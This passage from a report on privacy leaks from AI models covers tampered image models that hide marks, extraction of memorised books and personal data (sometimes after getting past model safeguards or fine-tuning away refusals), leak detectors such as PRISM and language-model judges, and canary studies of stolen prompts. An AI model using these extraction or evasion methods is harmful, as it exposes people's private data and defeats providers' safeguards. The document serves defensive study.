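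The marks are hard for a user to find. Braun and colleagues trained two classifiers on statistical features used in image forensics, such as patterns of noise. In most cases, given one marked and one unmarked picture, these classifiers would pick out the marked one 63% to 79% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They did no better than guessing on OmniGen2's pictures of one subject, winning a jackpot. The classifiers had also learned from hundreds of pictures labelled as marked or unmarked, which a real user wouldn't have. A specialised detector might do better, but someone would have to suspect the model before trying one.

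Scanning the conversation for hostile text doesn't help either. Standard prompt-injection scanners flagged none of the conversations, because a statement such as "I have depression" is ordinary and the hostile part is in the model.

This attack requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so an outsider who only sends Maya an email can't install the mark. Maya can reduce the risk by downloading the model from its original publisher and checking that the file matches the official one. This wouldn't help if the publisher were the attacker.

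Braun and colleagues also advise people not to generate pictures in a conversation where they have discussed something sensitive. A new conversation should prevent the leak even if someone has tampered with the model, because the mark depends on what is in the context window. But it won't help if the assistant has saved the sensitive fact as a memory and adds it to every new conversation.

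## Training data reproduced in text and images

A model's weights can store pieces of the text and pictures it was trained on, so the model may reveal a private detail that nobody has mentioned in the conversation. Starting a new conversation doesn't prevent this, because it clears the context window but doesn't change the weights.

### How a model comes to store a passage

Training adjusts a model's weights so that each token in the training text becomes slightly more probable given the text before it. General patterns are enough to predict a lot of text. For example, a day of the week is a good guess after "the meeting is on" in anyone's email. But no general pattern predicts a stranger's phone number, so the model can only make those digits probable by storing information specific to that number, which researchers call memorisation.

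A string that appears once in the training data often has little effect on a model's weights, but each repetition pushes them in the same direction. The details most at risk are therefore unusual strings that appear many times, such as a phone number at the foot of every email someone sends. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that extraction increases with both repetition and model size.

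*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) also found that larger models reproduce more personal information from their training data. The study tested 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses by giving models the text that preceded each one in the training data. A model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, compared with 2.7% for a model with 160 million.

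### The chance of seeing it again

The probability q that a model will write a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt p and a passage of ℓ tokens, y₁ to y_ℓ,

q = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(y_ℓ | p, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁)

If a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 87%, the probability q of generating the whole passage in one attempt is 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.001. An attacker who makes n independent attempts has a 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ chance of seeing the passage at least once, which is about 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 3,000.

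### Why reproduction isn't proof

A model can reproduce a training passage without having memorised it if the prompt contains the passage or the wording is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar ones that can't have been in the model's training data.

In one test, the open model OLMo 2 32B received 50 tokens from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and had to continue them. Half the passages came from entries in its training data, and half from entries dated after that data ends. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones. The second figure is the false-positive rate, so predictability alone could account for about 24% (1.84 / 7.54) of the apparent ten-token extractions. When the model had to produce 50 tokens,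 it succeeded with 0.74% of the training passages and one of the new ones, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

The same comparison can test a single passage. The researchers choose an acceptable false-positive rate α, then measure q for the passage and for N unseen ones. They calculate

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages with q at least as high) / (N + 1)

and claim memorisation only if the p-value is no greater than α. With 999 unseen passages and α = 1%, at most nine of them may score as high as the passage under test. If that passage were also unseen, its rank among the 1,000 would be random, so the test would wrongly flag it no more than 1% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the unseen passages are similar in source, style and length. A passage that fails the test may still be in the weights, because another prompt might bring it out.

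To measure memorisation of whole books, Cooper and colleagues paired four titles in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage of that length in the paired newer book, excluding quotations from older texts. The probability thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

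Much of this text would never appear in practice. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of seeing it. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if it passes the threshold and someone could realistically generate it. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls to 12.3%.

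Courts in copyright cases have begun to consider whether a model contains copies of its training data. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe a German ruling that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics and a British one that the image model Stable Diffusion didn't contain copies of its training pictures. They expect US courts to find a copy in a model only if the copy is straightforward to extract.

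### Books from commercial models

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that an outsider could extract hundreds of exact training sequences from a language model, some of them rare and sensitive. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they counted only outputs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched passages in a large collection of similar text.

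In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered much longer texts. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and had them continue it in stages. They counted only blocks of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. In the best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get past safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok continued the text without this step.

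The settings differed between models, so these figures aren't a ranking, and none of the four models is current. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily.

### Fine-tuning that revives recall

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, but the text may still be in the weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on only Haruki Murakami's books, training them to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 51 books by other authors. The longest passages the models reproduced verbatim from these books were over 460 words.

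The paper's main measure is the share of a book's words that fall in runs of five or more words matching the generated text, pooled over 100 attempts at every passage. The average was 48.5%. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that this measure is invalid because five-word matches are often coincidences and a detailed summary can supply much of a passage's wording. Cooper also estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500.

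The lengths of the matching passages in the paper's current version support much of this criticism. Runs of five to nine words make up 76.6% of the matching text, while runs of 50 or more words make up 5.6%, or roughly 3% of an average book. Liu and colleagues give a chance level of 11.1%, found by comparing each book with text the models had written about unrelated books. That comparison doesn't account for help from the summaries. A better control would use summaries of books published after the models were trained.

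The long runs are much harder to dismiss, and GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B both with and without chat training. On the five-word measure, coverage reached 92.0% without chat training and fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% with it. Fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Cooper suggests that some of this increase may come from the model learning to write more like a novelist, but the results fit the idea that chat training mostly hides memorised text.

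### From books to personal data

Popular books are close to a worst case for memorisation, because the web contains many copies of them and quotations from them. Liu and colleagues found that coverage was higher for books with more ratings on Goodreads, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But Maya's diagnosis would probably appear online once or twice, if at all. The results for books show that models can store long texts and that refusals can hide this, but we can't use those results to estimate how often private facts leak.

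Personal details are also short, so false positives are more likely. If a company's email addresses all have the form first.last, a model can guess one from an employee's name. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) argues that cues like this in prompts can inflate estimates of memorisation. Researchers therefore need to check the output against the training data. For *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave the open model GPT-J-6B a blank email header 5,000 times. It produced an average of 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails in its training data. A US regulator had made the energy company's emails public.

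Further training can increase such leaks even when it involves no personal data. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained three models to answer factual questions, using a set of 1,052 that contained no email addresses. Before and after this training, they asked each model for the addresses of 200 people in the Enron emails, leaving out addresses that followed common patterns. They also asked it to list any Enron addresses it knew:

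| Model | Requested addresses recalled, before → after | Real addresses listed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% → 5.0% | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% → 13.5% | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% → 37.0% | 50 → 83 |

DeepSeek refused exactly as often as before, so a developer who monitored only refusals would have missed the change. The figures come from the point in training where recall was highest, which makes the increase look somewhat larger. The models never produced any of 100 invented addresses, which suggests they weren't just guessing. But the invented addresses combined a few letters with two digits, so they may have been harder to guess than the real ones. The Enron emails are also a widely used public dataset, with far more copies online than a private mailbox would have.

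Google found no personal information in Gemma 3's memorised outputs, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). But the test sampled from all the training data, most of which presumably contains no personal details, so it could easily miss a small number of leaks.

### Data from later stages of training

After learning from web text, a model usually trains on smaller collections of questions, answers and worked solutions, which developers call alignment data when they use them to shape the model's behavior. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered some of this data by giving models only the formatting that opens a user's turn. This formatting first appears in the later stages of training, so the models tended to continue with requests like those they had trained on.

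The model Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B reproduced some questions from its reinforcement learning data word for word. The researchers found this surprising because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to predict the questions. Even so, the training raised the probability of the model generating some questions from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

Barbero and colleagues estimate that a search for similar wording would undercount the extracted data at least tenfold, because the models often changed details such as the options in a multiple-choice question. So they used another model to find outputs close in meaning to a training example. But they chose the similarity cut-off by hand, and two standard maths problems can be very similar without one being a copy of the other. A comparison with unseen problems, like the one Cooper and colleagues recommend, would show how much of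 the larger count is memorisation. The extraction method also applies only to open models, since commercial services normally control the formatting.

### When image models copy

Many image models are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that such models, including Stable Diffusion, could regenerate individual training pictures.

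Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that models learn to make good pictures well before they start to copy their training pictures. The time to reach good quality doesn't depend on the number of training pictures, but the time before copying begins grows in proportion to it. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports the same pattern in several models, including Stable Diffusion, and suggests stopping training early.

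Memorisation also depends on the size of the model and its training set. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, developed a theory that predicts how large a model must be before memorisation takes over, though they tested it on simplified data. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports difficulty finding any set-up in which a model produced reasonable images and later memorised its training data. It conjectures that most practical datasets are so large that memorisation would take longer than any reasonable training run.

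These results apply to a collection as a whole and may not hold for every picture in it. If one photograph appears hundreds of times, the model trains on it hundreds of times as often and could memorise it long before the rest. This would explain how Stable Diffusion could copy some pictures despite its huge training set. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) shows that ordinary prompts can produce such copies, so a user may also produce one by accident.

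Some image models generate a picture token by token, like text, and these also memorise training images. In *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025) greatly reduced extraction of these images, with little loss of quality, by altering the components that memorised most. For diffusion models, *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) proposes steering generation away from memorised pictures without retraining. The memorised information may remain in the weights, so anyone who runs an open model could leave out the steering.

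### Cleaning the training data

Repetition increases memorisation, so developers can remove duplicates before training. This works best on exact copies. An email quoted in a dozen replies, each with different surrounding text, is harder to catch. Even when duplicates are removed, a large model may still memorise the remaining copy. Subramani and colleagues also recommend aggressively filtering and anonymising the data, but a filter is likely to miss many facts that depend on context, as RECONS did in agents' messages.

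Redacting a document doesn't help if a model has already trained on the original. Wang and Asokan (2026) demonstrated this in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* with text-diffusion models, which can fill in gaps anywhere in a passage. They fine-tuned two of these models on 10,000 Enron emails and had them fill in the missing details in redacted copies. This recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many personal details as giving the models only the text before each detail. Luo and colleagues had found that text-diffusion models leak fewer personal details than ordinary language models, but that comparison used only the preceding text.

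### Training with differential privacy

Training a model with differential privacy limits how much each example can change the weights, then adds random noise to the combined change.

Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model in *VaultGemma* (2025) using differential privacy from the start, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Apart from a tiny allowance δ, including a particular sequence in the training data can make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely. Google tested the model on about a million samples of its training data and found no memorisation, exact or approximate. The same kind of test found memorisation in every ordinary Gemma model.

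The guarantee applies to individual sequences rather than to people. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and seven copies of a sequence have a combined ε of up to 14, which raises the limit from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. Someone whose phone number appears in hundreds of documents has almost no formal protection, although their actual protection may be better than this worst case suggests.

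Privacy also made the model less useful. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 1B, and its developers say it performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma averaged 43.2% factual accuracy on one set of topics, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. The two models also differ in design and training, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

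### Blocking copied text

A provider can also compare a model's output with known texts and block any match. When Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it often returned an empty response with a notice naming the book it had started to reproduce.

Such filters can stop long copies but are poorly suited to personal data. A filter that blocks only long matches will let an email address through, while one that blocks every ten-token match will also block many ordinary phrases. Exact matching also misses copies with small changes, and Gemma 3 produced about 24 times as many approximate copies as exact ones. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) had already made this objection. The problem is worse for private facts, because a model can reveal Maya's diagnosis in any wording.

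### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove the influence of particular data without training a new model from scratch. Researchers often judge it by whether the model still gives the unwanted answer. But *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) cites many cases where the answer came back after someone rephrased the question or asked it in another language. A little more fine-tuning, or storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, could also bring it back.

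Some of the evidence that unlearned models retain hidden knowledge is ambiguous. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that several unlearned models quickly recovered forgotten data when trained on it again, but they might have relearned it from that training. *Representational Inertia* (2026) describes restoring forgotten knowledge by copying internal activity from the original model into the unlearned one. Because the original model might have supplied the knowledge, the researchers also ran a test using information from the unlearned model alone. This recovered part of what was missing, which is better evidence that some of the knowledge had remained.

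Unlearning can also remove too much. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), standard tests check subjects far from the deleted material and can miss severe damage to closely related knowledge. A provider that removed Maya's diagnosis from a model would need to check that the model could still answer questions about epilepsy. Training a new model without the data avoids both problems, but is far too expensive to do for every deletion request.

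### When conversations become training data

If a provider trains on users' conversations or agent logs, private information can spread beyond the session in which someone shared it. A later model might reveal Maya's diagnosis to someone with no access to her files. Agent logs are especially risky because they repeat so much information. The agents that moved her meeting made five copies of the diagnosis, and would make more each time they handled an appointment. If they worded each copy differently, a program that removes duplicates could miss them.

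Barbero and colleagues showed that models can reproduce examples from the later stages of training, where developers would be likely to use such logs. Wang and Asokan also recovered users' prompts from the replies to them, again with text-diffusion models. If such a model had been trained on Maya's conversation, Tom might be able to recover part of her request from the email he received. But the models in that experiment were trained on a small collection of conversations five times, so each conversation appeared in training far more often than it would in a large training run. The experiment shows that this kind of leak is possible, but not how likely it is for an ordinary user.

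A guarantee like VaultGemma's, which covers each sequence separately, would give Maya little protection if her history filled many sequences. Deleting the health note from her assistant's memory wouldn't help either, because it doesn't change a model already trained on the note. Providers can avoid the problem by keeping private conversations and agent logs out of the training data.

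## Detecting leaks

An operator can check an agent's outputs before they reach anyone, or search them afterwards for leaks. The simplest detectors look only at the characters in a text. Others use the surrounding words, the recipient or the model's own probabilities, which lets them find more kinds of leak but usually requires access to more private data.

### Patterns and randomness

Many secrets have a fixed format. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, issues keys in two parts. The first part is a 20-character identifier that usually begins with AKIA, so a scanner can find it with a simple pattern. Card numbers end in a check digit calculated from the other digits. Only one random number in ten passes this check, so a scanner that applies it avoids most false alarms from numbers such as order numbers.

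The second part of an AWS key is 40 characters with no fixed beginning. To find strings like this, scanners measure how random a string looks:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the string made up of the character c. The password "Summer2026" scores 2.9 bits, while a random 40-character key typically scores about 4.8. A threshold of 4.5 bits would separate them, but no string of 20 characters can reach it, because even 20 different characters score only log₂ 20, or 4.3. A lower threshold would catch shorter keys but also more harmless strings, such as file checksums. Some scanners, including the open-source TruffleHog, can try a suspected key on the service that issued it. This removes many false alarms, but it doesn't work for a password to a company's internal system.

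Neither test would find Maya's PIN. It is only four digits, and a scanner that flagged every four-digit number would flag every year.

If the operator already knows the secrets, a program can search the output for them. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a way to do this without keeping a readable list of the secrets. The program cuts each secret into overlapping runs of eight characters and stores a hash, or scrambled value, of each run. It then cuts up the output in the same way and looks for matching hashes. This finds fragments of a key as well as the whole key, but it can't find a four-digit PIN, which is shorter than eight characters.

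An exact search for private material misses a leak if the model changes the characters, for example by writing a PIN in words. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by converting the private material and the output to a standard form before comparing them, but their search still missed leaks in which the model had reworded the material.

### Names and other personal data

A personal-data recogniser also uses the words around a string. It is a language model, usually a small one, that labels each word as a person, a place, a date and so on. In "May called from Reading", it has to label May as a person and Reading as a place. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source recogniser, combines such a model with patterns for things like phone numbers.

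A recogniser finds names that no list would contain, but the personal data it finds isn't necessarily a leak. In a message to Tom, it would flag "Maya" and "Thursday", which he needs, and miss "she can't be in a room with flickering lights", which he shouldn't see. Presidio made both kinds of mistake in Ogundoyin and Ikram's tests. Adding rules about who may receive each kind of data, as RECONS does, helps only if the recogniser finds the data first.

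### Reading the text in pictures

An operator can check a screenshot by first running text recognition, which finds the writing in an image and converts it to characters. A scanner or recogniser can then search that text. This would have given the companies in the PixelLeak cases a chance to find the billing records their agents had published.

Reading errors add up over a long key. If the program reads each character correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will read a 40-character key perfectly 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). An exact search will miss the key in the other third of cases. A search that tolerates two wrong characters will find it 99% of the time, but will also match more harmless strings. A single misread digit in a card number always makes it fail the check-digit test, so the scanner rejects it even though a person could read the real number in the picture.

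Text recognition also can't detect a leak in a photograph that contains no writing, such as the festival picture an agent might send to an employer. Checking such a photograph requires a model that can interpret pictures. A prompt stored in the file's metadata requires a separate check, and hidden marks require forensic tests.

### Using a model as a judge

A language-model judge receives the output and a list of facts the output shouldn't reveal, and decides whether it reveals each one. The operator can also tell the judge who the recipient is and what the task requires. Because the judge responds to meaning, it can recognise "seizure disorder" as a disclosure of epilepsy.

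The list of forbidden facts is itself a risk because it is another copy of the secrets. If an outside company runs the judge, that company receives them too. The judge also can't check for facts missing from the list. If the output contains hostile instructions, the judge may follow them, just as an agent might.

Researchers test judges by comparing their decisions with those of human raters, but a high rate of agreement can be misleading when leaks are rare. Suppose people find 50 leaks in 1,000 outputs. A judge finds 30 of them and wrongly flags 20 other outputs. It agrees with the people on 960 outputs, or 96%, yet it has missed 40% of the leaks. A judge that never flagged anything would agree 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

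κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In this example, chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%, so κ is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.58. The judge that never flags anything has a κ of zero.

The choice of judge can also change a published result, as it did in Gomaa and colleagues' simulated negotiations.

The following table shows how each kind of detector would probably handle different ways of revealing Maya's epilepsy:

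| How the output reveals it | Pattern or exact search | Personal-data recogniser | Judge with a list of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it in other words | Misses it | Flags Maya's name, and perhaps the condition | Usually catches it |
| States it in Polish | Misses it | Often misses it if trained on English | Usually catches it |
| Spells it with the first letter of each sentence | Misses it | Misses it | May miss it |
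| Says she can't drive and must avoid flickering lights | Misses it | Flags only her name | Catches it only if it makes the same inference as the reader |

Even a good judge has difficulty detecting leaks through inference, because what readers can infer depends on what they already know. Tom may learn a great deal from a remark about Thursdays that means nothing to the judge. A judge that reads one reply at a time also can't detect the statistical traces that Fairoze and colleagues found across many harmless replies.

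### Watching the model as it writes

PRISM, the system Tapwal and colleagues built, checks for leaks while a model is still generating its output. When a model composes a sentence, it usually has several plausible next words. When it copies a key from its context window, only one next token is right, so a model that copies reliably must be nearly certain of each token. If it gives the correct token a probability of q and has a vocabulary of V tokens, its uncertainty about the next token is at most

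−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) + (1 − q) log(V − 1)

With q = 95% and 32,000 tokens, this is about 7% of the maximum possible uncertainty. But a model can be just as certain when it copies a harmless file name or finishes a common phrase, so low uncertainty doesn't prove that it is copying a secret. In the training data, average uncertainty was 9.4% of the maximum for outputs that leaked and 18.3% for those that didn't. The standard deviation was 14 percentage points in each group, so the two groups overlapped heavily.

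PRISM therefore combines 16 signals. Some describe the model's probabilities, some look for text that resembles a key, and others record things like whether the agent has used a tool. A formula turns the signals f₁ to f₁₆ into a risk score between 0 and 1:

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁f₁ + … + w₁₆f₁₆ + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from training. The pattern for key-like text received the largest weight, followed by two measures of how certain the model is. Seven signals received no weight. PRISM lets a token through if its score is below 0.3, masks it if the score is between 0.3 and 0.6, and stops the output if the score is 0.6 or higher.

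PRISM can still let the beginning of a secret through. In one example from the paper, the model began copying a key at about the 16th token, and its uncertainty fell below the warning level at about the 20th. A program that displays text as the model writes it would need to delay its output by a few tokens to keep the start of the key off the screen.

Tapwal and colleagues trained the formula on outputs from 195 tasks at a simulated healthcare company, then tested it on 2,000 tasks at a simulated payments company with 40 different secrets. Four small open models worked on each task in turn, and the requests ranged from ordinary-looking ones to explicit attempts to extract keys. Without protection, 70.4% of tasks leaked a secret under the mildest requests and 73.5% under the most hostile, so the attacks made little difference.

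| Detector | Tasks that still leaked | Leaking tasks it stopped | Copies of secrets left per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | – | 11.52 |
| Presidio | 65.8% | 8% | 3.01 |
| TruffleHog | 64.2% | 10% | 5.97 |
| Judge model | 63.1% | 11% | 3.36 |
| detect-secrets, another scanner | 43.3% | 39% | 0.45 |
| Trained word-labelling model | 15.0% | 79% | 0.15 |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 100% | 0.00 |

(The paper gives PRISM's detection rate as 71.2%, which is hard to reconcile with its having stopped every leak. For all the detectors in the table, the paper's rate equals the fall in the share of leaking tasks. The researchers seem to have divided by all 2,000 tasks instead of the 1,424 that leaked, so the third column divides by 1,424.)

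The scanners' results look very different depending on whether you count copies of secrets or tasks. The detect-secrets scanner removed 96% of the copies but left at least one in 43% of tasks, and one working password is enough for an attacker. The scanners ran with their default settings, and Presidio isn't mainly designed to find passwords, while PRISM's training examples came from the same team of agents.

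The judge's result is probably not a fair test of judges, because something may have gone wrong in the set-up. The judge's figures exactly match those of a simple rule-based filter, even when broken down by how hostile the requests were, and it took an average of half an hour per task.

PRISM's perfect score covers only secrets that appeared in plain text, because the researchers identified leaks by searching for each secret's exact characters. One of their 13 attack categories involved encoded secrets, but a successfully encoded secret wouldn't have counted as a leak. They list encoded and fragmented secrets as future work.

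The paper's figures on false alarms contradict each other. It reports no false alarms, but 30.8% of the tasks that didn't leak had risk scores between 0.65 and 0.75, a range in which PRISM is supposed to stop the output. The paper says PRISM only masked parts of these outputs, but that would still be a false alarm. The paper also reports that 89.3% of outputs passed through unchanged, although PRISM must have changed at least the 71.2% that would otherwise have leaked. The actual false-alarm rate could therefore be anywhere from near zero to about 31%.

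It isn't clear how much watching the model's probabilities helps. In a separate test on 200 tasks, a version of PRISM that used only the text had a leak rate of 1.4%, compared with zero for the full version. This suggests that most of PRISM's advantage came from training a detector on the right kind of text, which is good news for operators who rent a model and can't see its probabilities.

### Canaries

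A canary is a unique fake secret that an operator plants where only an intruder or a careless agent would expose it. For example, Maya's employer could put a false password in a file that no task requires. If the password later appears in an agent's message, or someone tries to log in with it, the company knows the file has leaked.

Canaries produce very few false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a planted password that exists in only one place. A login attempt is better evidence of a leak than a visit to a planted link, since security software and chat programs open links automatically. But a canary works only if someone copies it exactly and then uses it or puts it where the operator is looking. An agent that summarises the file but leaves out the password won't trigger an alarm.

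HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, used canaries to find out what happens to prompts on their way to a model. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, November 2026) covers about two million prompts that Dragos sent to AI services with fake secrets inside. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the secrets included unique links and AWS keys. The keys were real but belonged to empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them. Each secret went out in only one request, so any use of it identified the prompt, the model, the router that carried the request and the privacy setting.

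A request may pass through several companies, including routers that forward it and resellers that compete on price. Researchers traced these routes by including in their requests the address of a picture on their own server, which recorded every system that fetched it. They also sent slightly faulty requests, because each router added its own wrapper to the error message it passed back. Of the about 2,000 routes they traced, several hundred included a system they couldn't identify.

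*Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) found that attackers were stealing data from at least three companies that run models, none of which knew. In the largest case, the researchers had sent a couple of hundred keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and the attackers stole every request from those periods. Some of the stolen keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so a detector that reads generated text would have had nothing to check. The stolen keys led to tens of thousands of calls to AWS, some within hours.

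Prompts also leaked without a break-in. Some resellers logged the prompts that passed through them, and people then tried the passwords they contained by hand. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. For prompts marked to prevent data collection or storage, the share was about two-thirds, so the setting gave no visible protection. Someone shared one of the links in a workplace chat 24 days after the researchers had sent it. The researchers had told the provider only the link's first eight characters, so the full link must have come from a stored copy of the prompt.

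An agent sends its context window to a model provider at every step, so Maya's diagnosis would follow the same route even if no reply mentioned it. Canaries can show that this route leaks and which requests were affected. They don't always identify the company responsible, because every company on the route can read the whole prompt. The experiment also can't measure what share of prompts people steal, because a thief who read a prompt but didn't use the key in it would have left no trace. Dragos sells security products, and so does McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian.

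On 22 November, the router company OpenRouter removed three providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that the company also withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution, and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter still hadn't named the three providers by 1 December, and KBY Technologies notes that nobody has said whether they are the three that Dragos found.

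### When most alarms are false

Canaries are unusual in producing so few false alarms. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 outputs a day and 0.5% of them leak. A detector with a 90% true-positive rate and a 2% false-positive rate gives these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless outputs | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

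Only 45 of the 244 alarms, or 18%, are real. If a person needs three minutes to check each alarm, checking all 244 takes about 12 hours a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the company would have to reduce the false-positive rate to about 0.45%.

One solution is to send the alarms to a second, slower detector. If it has a 90% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 40 real leaks and 10 false alarms will remain. Checking these takes two and a half hours, but the company misses about 10 leaks a day instead of 5. The errors probably won't be fully independent, because both detectors may misclassify the same text.

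When Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for secrets that agents could piece together from hints, their judge had a false-positive rate of only about 0.3%, but such leaks were so rare that every alarm was false. PRISM's test is too small to rule out the same problem. Even if PRISM raised no false alarms on the 576 tasks that didn't leak, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.5%. At 10,000 outputs a day, that would mean about 50 false alarms, as many as there are real leaks.

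False alarms also distort measured leak rates. If a detector flags a share a of outputs, and its true- and false-positive rates are t and f, the real leak rate is

(a − f) / (t − f)

In the example, this gives (2.44% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or the correct 0.5%. But if f were actually 2.4%, the same number of alarms would mean a leak rate of only 0.05%. To measure rare leaks, a researcher therefore needs to know the judge's false-positive rate very precisely.

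### Where to check, and what a clean result proves

A detector is most useful just before information reaches a new recipient. An agent's tool-call arguments can be checked before the tool runs, attachments before upload, and messages before another agent reads them. Checking only the final reply would have missed most of the leaking runs in El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests. Copilot's safeguard against pictures failed in SearchLeak because it ran too late.

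A company needs to check prompts before they leave its systems, because it can't see what a provider or reseller does with them. McDaniel recommends looking for passwords and keys on the employee's computer, where GitGuardian's product also runs. A pattern scanner is a good choice there because it is fast and doesn't send the text to anyone else.

The company's response to an alarm should depend on how often the alarms are right. In the example, automatically blocking every flagged output would stop 199 harmless ones a day. That may be acceptable for messages to strangers but not for every step of an agent's work. For less serious alarms, the program could have the agent rewrite the message, though an agent that can keep trying may eventually find wording the detector misses.

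If a detector finds no leaks in n independent outputs, the true leak rate is probably below

3 / (n × t)

where t is its true-positive rate, and "probably" means with 95% confidence. For 1,000 clean outputs and t = 90%, the limit is 0.33%, which still allows 33 leaks a day among 10,000 outputs. This holds only if the tested outputs resemble the ones people will see in practice and the detector is equally good at finding the leaks they contain. A scanner may find 90% of AWS keys and none of the messages that hint at a diagnosis.

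An unused canary is even weaker evidence of safety, because someone who wanted to know about Maya's health could read the entire prompt and have no reason to try the key.

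## Restricting what data reaches the model and where it can go

An agent can't reveal a diagnosis it never received, however cleverly someone asks for it. If it does have the diagnosis, it still can't send it to a stranger when the program that runs its tools blocks the call. Unlike privacy instructions and training, these controls mostly don't rely on the model's discretion. They are difficult to apply because the agent still needs enough data and freedom to do its job.

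### Giving the agent less

The simplest control is a narrow permission. Maya's assistant needs her availability, so her employer could connect it to a version of her calendar that shows only when she is free or busy. The assistant could then offer Tom Friday at ten without receiving any information about the clinic.

An agent usually gets documents from a search, which typically returns anything the user may read. That can include private information about the user, so when the agent writes to someone else, the search should also leave out whatever the recipient may not read. In LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026), Wenjie Fu, the lead author of CI-Work, recommends filtering by role before data reaches the model. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' results support this, because their search step kept fetching secrets even after the researchers told the assistant to protect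 them.

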